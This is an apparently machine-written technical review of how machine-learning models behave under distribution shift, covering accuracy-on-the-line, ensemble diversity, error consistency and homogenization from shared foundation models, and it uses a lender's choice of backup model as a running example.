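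Agreement reliably followed the accuracy line only when the copies had different random starting values. When they differed in data order or data sample instead, their accuracy fell after the shift but their agreement stayed too high. For image models tested on corrupted pictures, accuracy predictions based on that agreement were off by an average of 37% and 36% of the true value, compared with 15% for copies with different starting values. If accuracy drops far enough while agreement barely changes, the models must be agreeing on more wrong answers. Vendors who fine-tune the same foundation model could therefore produce near-copies even if each uses its own sample of data. However, the samples in these experiments all came from the same dataset, and two lenders' records would probably differ more.

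Language models fine-tuned on the same task from different base models, in the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families, all fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement between models followed the same line.

### Models above the line

A model can also do better after a shift than the line predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference *effective robustness*. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, a model with 80% accuracy on the original images should score about 69% on the new ones. If it scores 74%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

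This measure alone can mislead. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a CIFAR-10 model's answers with random guesses puts it above the line on the probit scale, even though its accuracy falls on both test sets. Taori and colleagues also measure how much a technique raises accuracy on the shifted data, which they call *relative robustness*. None of the 204 models they tested scored high on both measures.

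The first striking exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million images with captions, while the usual ImageNet training set has about one million images. Mania and Sra describe it as the only model with improved robustness on ImageNet-V2. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so the cause wasn't obvious. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective as the main cause. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced ImageNet images with images from another collection, so they concluded that the source of the training images mattered most.

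More varied data doesn't always move models off the line, though. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on satellite images, the models became more accurate but stayed on the old line. Doing the same with wildlife photos produced a different line. They guess that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a camera is in a new position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. They also show, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a line appears when the training data contain no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining data may contain such information, and a model that learned from them can then rise above the line.

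A model above the line is attractive to a lender choosing a backup because it makes fewer mistakes after the shift than models that were equally accurate before it. But it may still get mostly the same cases wrong as they do. Mania and Sra suspected that CLIP's errors differ from those of earlier models, but they hadn't compared them.

### Language models since 2025

Most of this evidence is from 2019 to 2022 and concerns models that learned to sort images from a clearly defined dataset. A large language model learns from so much text that it may be unclear which inputs are out-of-distribution for it. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether their models had seen the test questions during pretraining, but in most cases they couldn't tell.

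Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested saved versions from each training run on seven other datasets for the same task. A version that does well on the original dataset tends to do well on the others, so all the scores rise and fall together. To remove this effect, they predicted each score from in-distribution accuracy and checked whether versions that did better than predicted on one shifted dataset also tended to do so on another.

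The study found no general pattern. The leftovers for a given pair of datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and larger models were no more consistent. Average scores also varied by model. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models scored 96% and 98% on it. On a dataset of science questions, OPT scored 77% and OLMo2 61%, but on a dataset of reworded sentences, OLMo2 scored 70% and OPT 50%, no better than chance. Two models with similar scores in ordinary tests can therefore lose accuracy under quite different shifts. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it compares overall scores, not answers to individual questions.

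*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's loss before a shift predicts its performance after the shift better than measures of its internal geometry do. *Loss* is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. But the relation between performance before and after a shift isn't always a straight line. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes bent and even V-shaped patterns, depending on the task and the model's size and training.

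*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared losses on different datasets for more than 6,000 saved versions of language models, changing one ingredient of training at a time to find what determines the relation between those losses. The results followed smooth curves, and as with CLIP, the choice of pretraining data moved the curves most. Model size and training settings had almost no effect. Replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, also made little difference. When both designs trained on the same educational web pages, their average losses on the test tasks were 4.04 and 3.88. With a broader text collection, the losses were 4.68 and 4.70.

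This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that language models with different pretraining data share one accuracy line. However, the two studies measured different things. The earlier one tested accuracy after all the models had been fine-tuned on the same task, which may have reduced some of their differences. The earlier paper also suggests that the models' pretraining texts may have been much alike. Either way, using a different architecture seems a poor way to get a model that responds differently to a shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike.

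## Shifts that break the line

Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models that are equally accurate on images from some hospitals can differ widely in accuracy at another. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in small patches of tissue, using Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. They tested the models on a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

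Chance in training doesn't explain the spread, which remained when each model was averaged over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't restore the line. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread considerably but didn't remove it. The test may also contain less information than its size suggests, because patches from one slide look alike, and a model that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with altered copies of a few images made accuracy after the shift more variable.

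Random noise can break the line too. The line fits CIFAR-10 models almost perfectly on foggy pictures, but with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, it accounts for only 44% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. Miller and colleagues suggest that the cause is a change in covariance, which describes how much the features of the data vary and how they vary together. Suppose a classifier relies on one feature that averages +m in one class and −m in the other, with standard deviation s. Its accuracy is Φ(m/s), and noise with standard deviation n changes that to

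Φ(m / √(s² + n²))

A classifier using a strong feature (m = 1.64, s = 1) and one using a faint feature (m = 0.164, s = 0.1) are both 95% accurate. Noise with n = 1 lowers the strong-feature classifier's accuracy to 88% and the faint-feature classifier's to below 57%. If the noise is proportional to each feature (n = s), both fall to 88%. With added noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for 93% of the variation.

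### When the better model does worse

In these cases, accuracy before the shift is a poor guide to accuracy after it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found that models with higher accuracy before a shift sometimes have lower accuracy after it. The usual cause is a *spurious feature*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not after a shift.

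Imagine a lending model that judges applicants by their debts and is right 90% of the time. Its developer adds a second cue, years with the same employer. In the old records this cue predicts repayment equally well, and its errors are independent of those of the debt cue. Training gives the new cue more and more weight because that reduces mistakes on the records. Then a recession closes the oldest employers, and long service counts against an applicant as strongly as it used to count in favour. If both cues are scores that follow a bell curve, the accuracies are:

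| Weight on years of service, relative to debts | Before the cue reverses | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 50.0% |

The ranking reverses after the recession. The last increase in weight adds less than one point before the recession and subtracts almost 22 points after it. Teney and colleagues prove this more generally for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature reduces the model's error before the shift and increases it afterwards, provided the feature's reliability changes enough.

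Their main evidence also comes from Camelyon17. They took ten networks of the same design, which differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating this with ten seeds gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one, though the differences on the familiar hospitals were small. They then trained many more final layers with a penalty for reacting to the same features, which produced a much wider range of models. As accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased across these models, accuracy on the new one first rose and then fell.

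Earlier studies could easily miss this trade-off. When the team kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes vanished. The plot instead showed a vertical strip of models with similar accuracy before the shift and very different accuracy after it, a pattern that an earlier large study had reported. Many researchers also keep only the version of each model that does best in-distribution, which discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. Comparing many architectures doesn't fix the problem, since different architectures often learn similar behaviour.

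Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear for research abstracts from a different period and for bird photos with swapped backgrounds. It was weaker for online comments and for old yearbook portraits, where it appeared only among the most accurate models. The relation was mostly positive for hospital readmission records. The team says it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

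They also propose that the pattern depends roughly on the size of the shift. After a mild shift, accuracies follow a rising line. A larger shift makes more features spurious, so accuracies may scatter or slope downward. After an extreme shift, nearly every cue the models learned is misleading, and all the models do badly. Models can therefore diverge most after intermediate shifts. After extreme shifts, their failures must overlap. If two models are each wrong on 80% of inputs, both are wrong on at least 60%.

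### Memorising wrong labels

Mistakes in the training data can also reverse the relation, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Suppose a lender's records wrongly list some borrowers who repaid as defaulters. No sensible cue explains these errors, so a model trained until it fits every record has to identify those borrowers by irrelevant details, called *nuisance features*. Relying on these features may do little harm at first, but a shift that changes them can change the model's answers.

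In the linear version of the problem, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. A few signal features determine the right answer, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. The result requires three conditions:

1. The classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size.
2. On average, the shift pushes the total downward by at least γ per unit of weight on those features.
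3. No total for a yes answer exceeds τγk before the shift, so a push of that size can overturn it.

If C is the largest such total and σ measures how much the shift varies, the chance that the shift turns a yes into a no is at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

This minimum is 46% for 20 nuisance features and 94% for 40 when τ = 0.1, M = 0.2 and the other constants equal 1. Wrong labels make a classifier use more nuisance features and give them more weight. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data raised accuracy before the shift but lowered it afterwards, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. When the labels were correct, more data raised accuracy both before and after the shift.

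Sanyal and colleagues saw the same reversal with images. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region partly predicted the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the networks hadn't fully memorised the noisy labels. Real datasets probably have much less label noise, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often the reversal occurs.

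In these experiments, spurious features did not reverse the correlation without label noise, but on the bird photos it reversed with no added noise. The strength of the shift may be one reason. The link between bird and background reverses in the bird photos, but in a similar test by Sanyal and colleagues with coloured digits, the link between colour and label only weakened.

### Reversals hidden inside a rising line

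Models' accuracy before and after a shift can rise together overall even when the relationship is reversed on most of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to judge whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. Across all of the roughly 71,000 new X-rays, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 picked out by the team's search method, the correlation was −0.60.

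Searching for images that reverse the correlation will usually turn some up, so the team chose the images with one set of models and checked the result on others. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. Its extent varied a lot between datasets. It covered only 6% of the new images in a test with sketches, about half of the comments in a test of toxic language, and roughly three quarters of the X-rays, the most extreme case.

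Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests contain no shift that makes spurious features harmful. This may help explain why rising lines are so common in research. They give a pandemic as one example of an event that could supply a better test.

### Diverging or failing together

A reversed cue could make the lenders' backup model either more useful or nearly worthless, depending on whether it relies on the same cue as the main model. Suppose model A relies on debts, while B and C both rely on years of service. Before the recession, both cues point to the right answer for every applicant, but each model misreads its cue for one applicant in ten, independently of the others. The recession then reverses the years-of-service cue for 40% of applicants. B and C are now each wrong on 42%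 of applicants (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), and both are wrong on 33% (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9²).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| B's and C's error rates | 10% | 42% |
| A and B both wrong | 1% | 4% |
| B and C both wrong | 1% | 33% |
| A and B disagree | 18% | 44% |
| B and C disagree | 18% | 18% |

Before the recession, all three models have the same accuracy and independent errors, so counting their mistakes gives no reason to prefer A over C as a backup for B. Afterwards, A is right on 90% of the cases B gets wrong, while C is right on only 21%. The error correlation between B and C rises from 0 to 0.63, but they disagree exactly as often as before, so staff who watch for disagreements would not notice the change.

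The outcome depends on whether the models rely on the same spurious feature and whether the shift changes that feature. Using different architectures helps little if the training data make one cue easy to learn. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six kinds of network to sort faces by gender, using photos in which hair colour was linked to gender. On test photos where that link had changed, average accuracy fell from 99% to 28%, far worse than guessing, and no network scored above 38%. On test photos with hair colours missing from the training photos, the average was still 88%.

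The average accuracy of five networks trained on coloured digits fell from 98% to 0.3% when the link between colour and digit changed. An average that low means that all five were wrong together on at least 98.5% of the images, though the experiment made colour an unusually strong cue.

Agreement between models normally follows the same line as accuracy, but *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that it lies above the accuracy curve when there are spurious correlations. The models then agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, presumably because the spurious correlation leads them to the same mistakes.

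The kind of cue also matters when there are more than two possible answers. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes cues tied to one wrong answer, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, from weaker cues that fit several answers. Combining models helped with the weaker cues, where wrong votes can split between answers. If a background makes every model wrongly answer "ship", voting can't correct the error.

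### Models that read and see

Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide evidence for both outcomes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that 15 such models, including leading ones, frequently relied on spurious cues. But the models may not all rely on the same cues. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased objects from photos, left the things that usually appear beside them, and asked models whether the objects were there. To isolate the effect of the scene, they subtracted each model's error rate on unrelated absent objects from its error rate on the erased ones. In other photos, they pasted text saying that a visible object wasn't there.

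Across 18 open models, reliance on the scene and reliance on text had a correlation of −0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. A model that resists one cue may therefore be vulnerable to the other. How models ranked on questions about random objects was also nearly unrelated to how they ranked on questions about objects that the scene suggested but didn't contain (correlation of −0.15).

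This makes ordinary accuracy a poor basis for choosing a backup. On new images from two collections, where 80% of questions were misleading, the model with the lowest ordinary error was wrong 30.4% of the time. Choosing by both ordinary error and measured reliance cut this to 18.8%. On a third collection, where nearly every model resisted the misleading scenes, adding reliance brought no clear gain. The comparison covers one model at a time, so it doesn't show how often two models missed the same question.

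Video models with nearly equal accuracy also responded differently to shifts. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. In each pair, the model that tied its reasoning more closely to what was visible lost 4–7% less accuracy after a shift.

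A model can also be unaffected by a misleading cue because it gives the same answer to almost every input. In *PragMatch* (2026), a test of whether models recognise sarcastic captions, inserting a few words into the images cut one model's accuracy on mismatched captions from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%. Two other models had little room to change because they answered "not sarcastic" to almost everything. Their errors would differ from the misled model's, but neither would be a good backup for it.

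Language models that only read text also have shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that they associate sentence structure with subject matter and use that link to answer. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), spurious associations in training text produce consistent, confident errors that persist in larger models. Mohammad and Younis found that models were similarly confident when misled by pasted text that denied the presence of a visible object. Their average confidence was 0.86, compared with 0.94 on ordinary images. A system that calls the backup only when the main model seems unsure would miss many of these mistakes.

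## Whether ensembles keep their diversity under shift

An ensemble is most useful when its members make different mistakes. In experiments with image classifiers, the members usually disagree more after a shift, but their combined answer is no more accurate than that of a single model that was equally accurate before the shift. These results don't quite support either of two views. Researchers long expected a shift to make members' mistakes differ more, because nothing in the training data forces models to agree about unfamiliar inputs. Others warn that ensembles lose their diversity just when it matters.

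### Why averaging helps

A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained separately, usually with the same design and data. Only the random starting values and the order of the training examples differ. Each network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the ensemble averages these probabilities.

Suppose three networks classify a photo of a cat as either a cat or a dog, and give "cat" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%. The average is 60%, so the ensemble is right even though the third network is wrong. The *Brier score* adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. *Uncertainty* here is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is zero when a model gives one answer a probability of 100%.

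| | First network | Second network | Third network | Average of the three | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The ensemble's Brier score is 0.12 better than the average network's, and its uncertainty is 0.12 higher. Both gaps equal the variance of the three predictions, added up over the two answers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use this variance as their measure of diversity:

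ensemble Brier score = average Brier score − diversity

ensemble uncertainty = average single-model uncertainty + diversity

So an ensemble always scores better than its members do on average, and the gap grows as they disagree more. But the formula doesn't compare the ensemble with a better single model the developer could have trained instead.

### More disagreement, but no extra protection

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted data included rebuilt test sets, images of the same categories from another source, and artificially corrupted pictures. Diversity was generally higher on the shifted images, as the older view predicts.

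The team then compared images for which the individual networks' average uncertainty was the same. Diversity on these images was almost the same before and after the shift, and any differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The ensembles disagreed more overall because the new test sets contained more images on which individual networks made uncertain predictions.

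A change in the mix of images is enough to produce this effect, as with the lenders' hard applicants. Suppose diversity is 0.01 on clear images and 0.10 on images that networks classify with low confidence. If the low-confidence images go from 10% to 40% of the total, average diversity rises from 0.019 to 0.046, even though the networks disagree exactly as much as before on each kind of image.

A larger single network can also improve predictions in much the same way as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 and on a rebuilt test set. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one small network. These improvements correlated at 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones, so the ensemble mostly helped with the images that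 the wider network also handled better.

The ensembles' accuracy after a shift also lay on the same line as single models' accuracy. When the team fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed architectures didn't land above the line either. The team built these by combining four models of similar accuracy, drawn from pools of 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models.

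Raw disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble tends to rise under shift, so it is misleading to say that the ensemble loses its diversity. But the ensemble doesn't appear to give more protection than a single, equally accurate model. Ensembles are still a dependable way to raise accuracy, as Abe and colleagues stress, and training a single network to match one isn't always easy. Their accuracy can still fall a long way under shift. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble correctly classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images but 57.5% of the most heavily corrupted ones, though it still did better than alternatives that need fewer computing resources. The average gap between the ensemble's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 21.

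Networks that learn from links between items, such as website users, gained even less from ensembling. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that after the pattern of links changed, ensembles of five networks gave the right answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did on one dataset, and less than 3% more on another.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

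Even if an ensemble is no more accurate than one good model, disagreement among its members might warn staff that conditions have changed. But measuring disagreement doesn't directly compare new inputs with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that developers have to check whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. If the members have all learned similar solutions, they can agree closely on a wrong answer.

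Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object, then used disagreement among the networks to pick out images from nine other collections that showed none of those objects. Disagreement did worse than a single network's *entropy*, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability. With the detection threshold set for a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate averaged 79% for disagreement and 62% for one network's entropy. On a collection of nature photos, the rates were 90% and 59%.

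This is because networks can disagree strongly only if each one is confident. If all five spread their probability over many answers, their predictions look much alike, so images that every network is uncertain about produce little disagreement. Disagreement worked best on a set of images chosen because a network was confidently wrong about them. A single network's uncertainty would not flag such images, so disagreement may still be worth measuring alongside entropy.

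Adding members doesn't necessarily make disagreement more informative. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated a team that could review only 10% of an ensemble's decisions. When the team reviewed the cases with the most disagreement, the share of errors it found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower than when it reviewed the cases with the highest entropy in the averaged prediction.

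In the study's simulation, each member's score for an input combines the true signal, ambiguity that affects all members alike, and the member's own noise. Averaging cancels the separate noise but leaves the shared ambiguity, so with the settings in the main simulations, even an ensemble of unlimited size would be wrong in 2.3% of cases. The shared ambiguity would cause all of those errors, and it causes no disagreement because it shifts every member's score in the same direction. The study didn't test trained networks, but the same reasoning applies to any group of models with a common weakness.

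### Measuring shared errors

To separate shared errors from lower accuracy, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called *error consistency*. It starts with the *observed overlap*, the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. The *expected overlap* is what independent errors would give, as in Mania and Sra's comparison: p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for models with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Error consistency, written κ, is the excess over this figure as a share of the largest conceivable excess:

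κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

When two models are equally accurate, κ is the same as the error correlation used for the lenders' models. Suppose two networks go from 95% to 60% accuracy after a shift:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one network wrong | 6% | 30% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 25% |
| Observed overlap | 94% | 70% |
| Expected overlap | 90.5% | 52% |
| Error consistency | 0.37 | 0.38 |

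After the shift, κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, so error consistency has hardly changed. But the networks split five times as often as before, and they fail together more than twelve times as often. The pair is therefore more diverse if measured by splits, less safe if measured by joint failures, and almost unchanged if measured by error consistency.

Error consistency (κ) is hard to interpret when accuracies differ. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 60%, κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model misses every input that the stronger one misses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) finds that such gaps severely limit the possible scores in many comparisons between networks and people. Scores for a single type of distortion can also be quite imprecise.

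### Networks and people on altered images

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet networks with ten people on three kinds of altered image: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among sixteen categories.

In all three tests, the networks' errors were more alike than the people's. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average error consistency between two people was 0.33. It was 0.71 between a standard network and one designed to imitate the brain's visual system, and about 0.07 between either network and people. The highest score, 0.79, came from two networks with different designs and depths, tested on line drawings. At that level, two networks that are each wrong on 40% of images would both be wrong on about 35%, compared with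 16% if their errors were independent. The second network would be right on about one in eight of the images the first got wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues warn that such networks may make less effective ensembles than developers would like. But all of the networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about models with different training data. It also doesn't show that altering the images made the networks more alike. Testing that would require comparing the networks' error consistency on normal and altered images.

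In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used published results to sort 65 combinations of distortion and strength into four levels of severity, based on how much people's accuracy fell. People tended to miss the same images under moderate distortion. Their errors overlapped less as images got harder, and the overlap largely disappeared at the most extreme level, where people were guessing.

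The overlap in wrong answers fell faster than the overlap in missed images. At very low contrast, for instance, people still missed many of the same images but chose different wrong answers. A severe shift can therefore make identical mistakes less common even when many failures still occur on the same images.

Xu and colleagues also compared networks with people. The errors of convolutional networks, the older design that Geirhos and colleagues tested, were more human-like than those of vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like under strong distortion. Under strong blur or noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. The two designs therefore probably respond differently to at least some distortions. However, the study didn't measure how often models of different designs missed the same image, so the results don't show whether one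 would be a good backup for the other.

### Penalising agreement

If separately trained networks are too alike, a developer can reward them for giving different answers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four ways of doing this by training 574 ensembles with various strengths of reward or penalty. Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward cut accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Results on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set followed the same pattern, so better performance after that shift didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

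Rewarding disagreement hurts large networks because most of their answers are already right and confident. If three networks all give the right answer a probability of 99%, they can differ more only if at least one becomes less sure of it. Ideally, training would make the networks differ only where they would otherwise be wrong, but the developer would need to identify those cases in advance. Abe and colleagues found that the images on which the reward created the most disagreement were usually ones that ordinary ensembles classified correctly.

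One way around this is to reward diversity only on artificial images. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) rewarded five networks for responding differently to images of random noise. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.6% to 93.3%, but accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images rose from 54.3% to 57.9%. Three methods that rewarded diversity on the training images achieved between 53.8% and 54.9% on the same corrupted images.

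Ordinary accuracy went down, so it can't explain the gain after the shift. The gain may not come entirely from different errors, however, because training on noise could also have made each network more robust. A similar doubt applies to *ST-LoRA* (2026). Its ensembles, which outlined crops in farm images, performed better under shifts when their members had trained on randomly altered images, but such training can also help a single network.

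Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, instead trained each new network to develop internal features that a simple formula couldn't reproduce from those of earlier networks. For pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, this lowered error consistency from 0.52 to about 0.45, and the accuracy of the combined answer rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Based on the networks' accuracies, both were wrong on roughly 2.9% of images without this training and 2.6% with it. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.3%. Making the internal features very different therefore removed only a small part of the overlap in errors, and the experiment didn't include a shift.

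### Learning to disagree about new data

Another approach targets spurious features directly. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method called Agree to Disagree, which trains several models to give the right answers on the training data while disagreeing with one another on unlabelled examples from a different source.

In the lending example, a model could rely on either low debts or long service and fit the old records equally well. Suppose the lender also has recent applications from people with low debts and short service, but doesn't yet know who will repay. If two models are trained to fit the old records but disagree about these applicants, they can do so by relying on different cues. If a recession then makes long service misleading, the model that relies on debts will still work.

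The method depends heavily on the new examples. If every recent applicant with low debts also has long service, the two cues still give the same answer, and the models must differ in some other way, perhaps by using irrelevant details. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms that results are sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data, and that the best choice depends on the learning algorithm. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) says suitable data can be expensive or hard to find, and uses artificially generated images instead.

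Before a recession, a lender would need loan applications in which the relevant cues point to different outcomes. It would also need a way to tell which model to trust, because two models trained to disagree can't both be right when their predictions conflict, and averaging them may only produce an uncertain prediction.

### Different training methods and data

Developers can also combine models that already differ. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, mostly comparing one standard ImageNet network with others of similar accuracy. Changing only the random starting values produced the smallest differences in errors. The differences grew as the team changed the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and finally the dataset.

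The standard network was 76.5% accurate, and a model trained on a separate set of captioned images was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%. A version of CLIP did better on human-made objects, while the standard network did better on nature photos. Each tended to be more confident when it alone was right, so averaging often favoured the correct model.

Even adding a much weaker model, a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy, raised the standard network's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. In another test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with an 82.9% accurate model and reached 86.7% by adding only models below 78%. The individual models lost no accuracy, because nobody had trained them to disagree. But all these results are for ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show that the models would still complement each other after a shift.

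Abe and colleagues included shifted images in their 2023 study of more than 1,000 mixed ensembles. At a given level of member accuracy, mixing architectures and training procedures usually helped a little. But the best ensembles contained the most accurate networks, which gave very similar answers, rather than weaker networks that were more diverse. This was also true on images from another source and on corrupted images.

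The source of the training data seems to matter more than the architecture, as with CLIP's robustness. A lender choosing a backup model would therefore probably gain most from an accurate one trained on different records.

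## Shared training data and shared foundation models

If the source of the training data matters more than a network's design, vendors who build different networks from the same data may end up with much the same blind spots. Vendors may also start from the same foundation model or train on a rival model's answers, and either practice can pass a flaw from one system to others.

### How a flaw passes from one system to another

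Suppose the lenders' three vendors all license the same 1,000 old loan records, and one borrower in a thousand is a seasonal worker. The chance that the records include no seasonal workers is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If so, none of the vendors can learn anything about this group, and all three models may reject seasonal workers who would have repaid. If each vendor collected its own 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets lacked seasonal workers would be 5%. Wrong labels in shared records can also spread, because every model that fits the records closely learns the same mistakes.

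A shared foundation model can pass on a flaw even if each vendor then trains it on its own records. If the foundation model represents seasonal and unemployed workers almost identically, later training may struggle to tell them apart. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foundation model has this flaw. Systems built on a flawed model misjudge 90% of seasonal workers, and systems built on a sound one misjudge 5%, so the expected error rate is 22%. The chance that three systems all misjudge a particular seasonal worker is then:

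- with three separately trained foundation models, 0.22³ ≈ 1.1%
- with one shared foundation model, 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 14.6%

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that if the later training is independent, models built on a shared foundation model have an expected joint failure rate at least as high as models built on separate ones. They add that repeating only the later training generally can't repair a blind spot in the foundation model.

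The remaining link is training on another model's outputs. Suppose vendors B and C have plenty of applications but few known outcomes, so they run the applications through A's model and train their own models on its outputs. Their training then treats A's mistakes as correct answers. If A's model is wrong on 10% of applicants, and B's and C's models each independently match its output 95% of the time, B's and C's models are each wrong on 14%. Both are wrong on about 9% of applicants, compared with 2% if their errors were independent. B and C need only A's outputs, not its data or its model, so a lender comparing the three products might never learn of the connection.

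Generative models can also get worse when they train on the outputs of earlier models, which *Position* (2026), a paper about low-resource communities, describes as *model collapse*. Collapse is a separate problem from shared mistakes. A student model can be nearly as accurate as its teacher and still be a poor backup for it if both make the same mistakes.

### Measuring homogenization

In 2022 a team led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford proposed a measure of how often different systems fail the same people. It divides the observed all-wrong rate by the rate that independent failures would give:

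homogenization = share of people failed by every system / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ)

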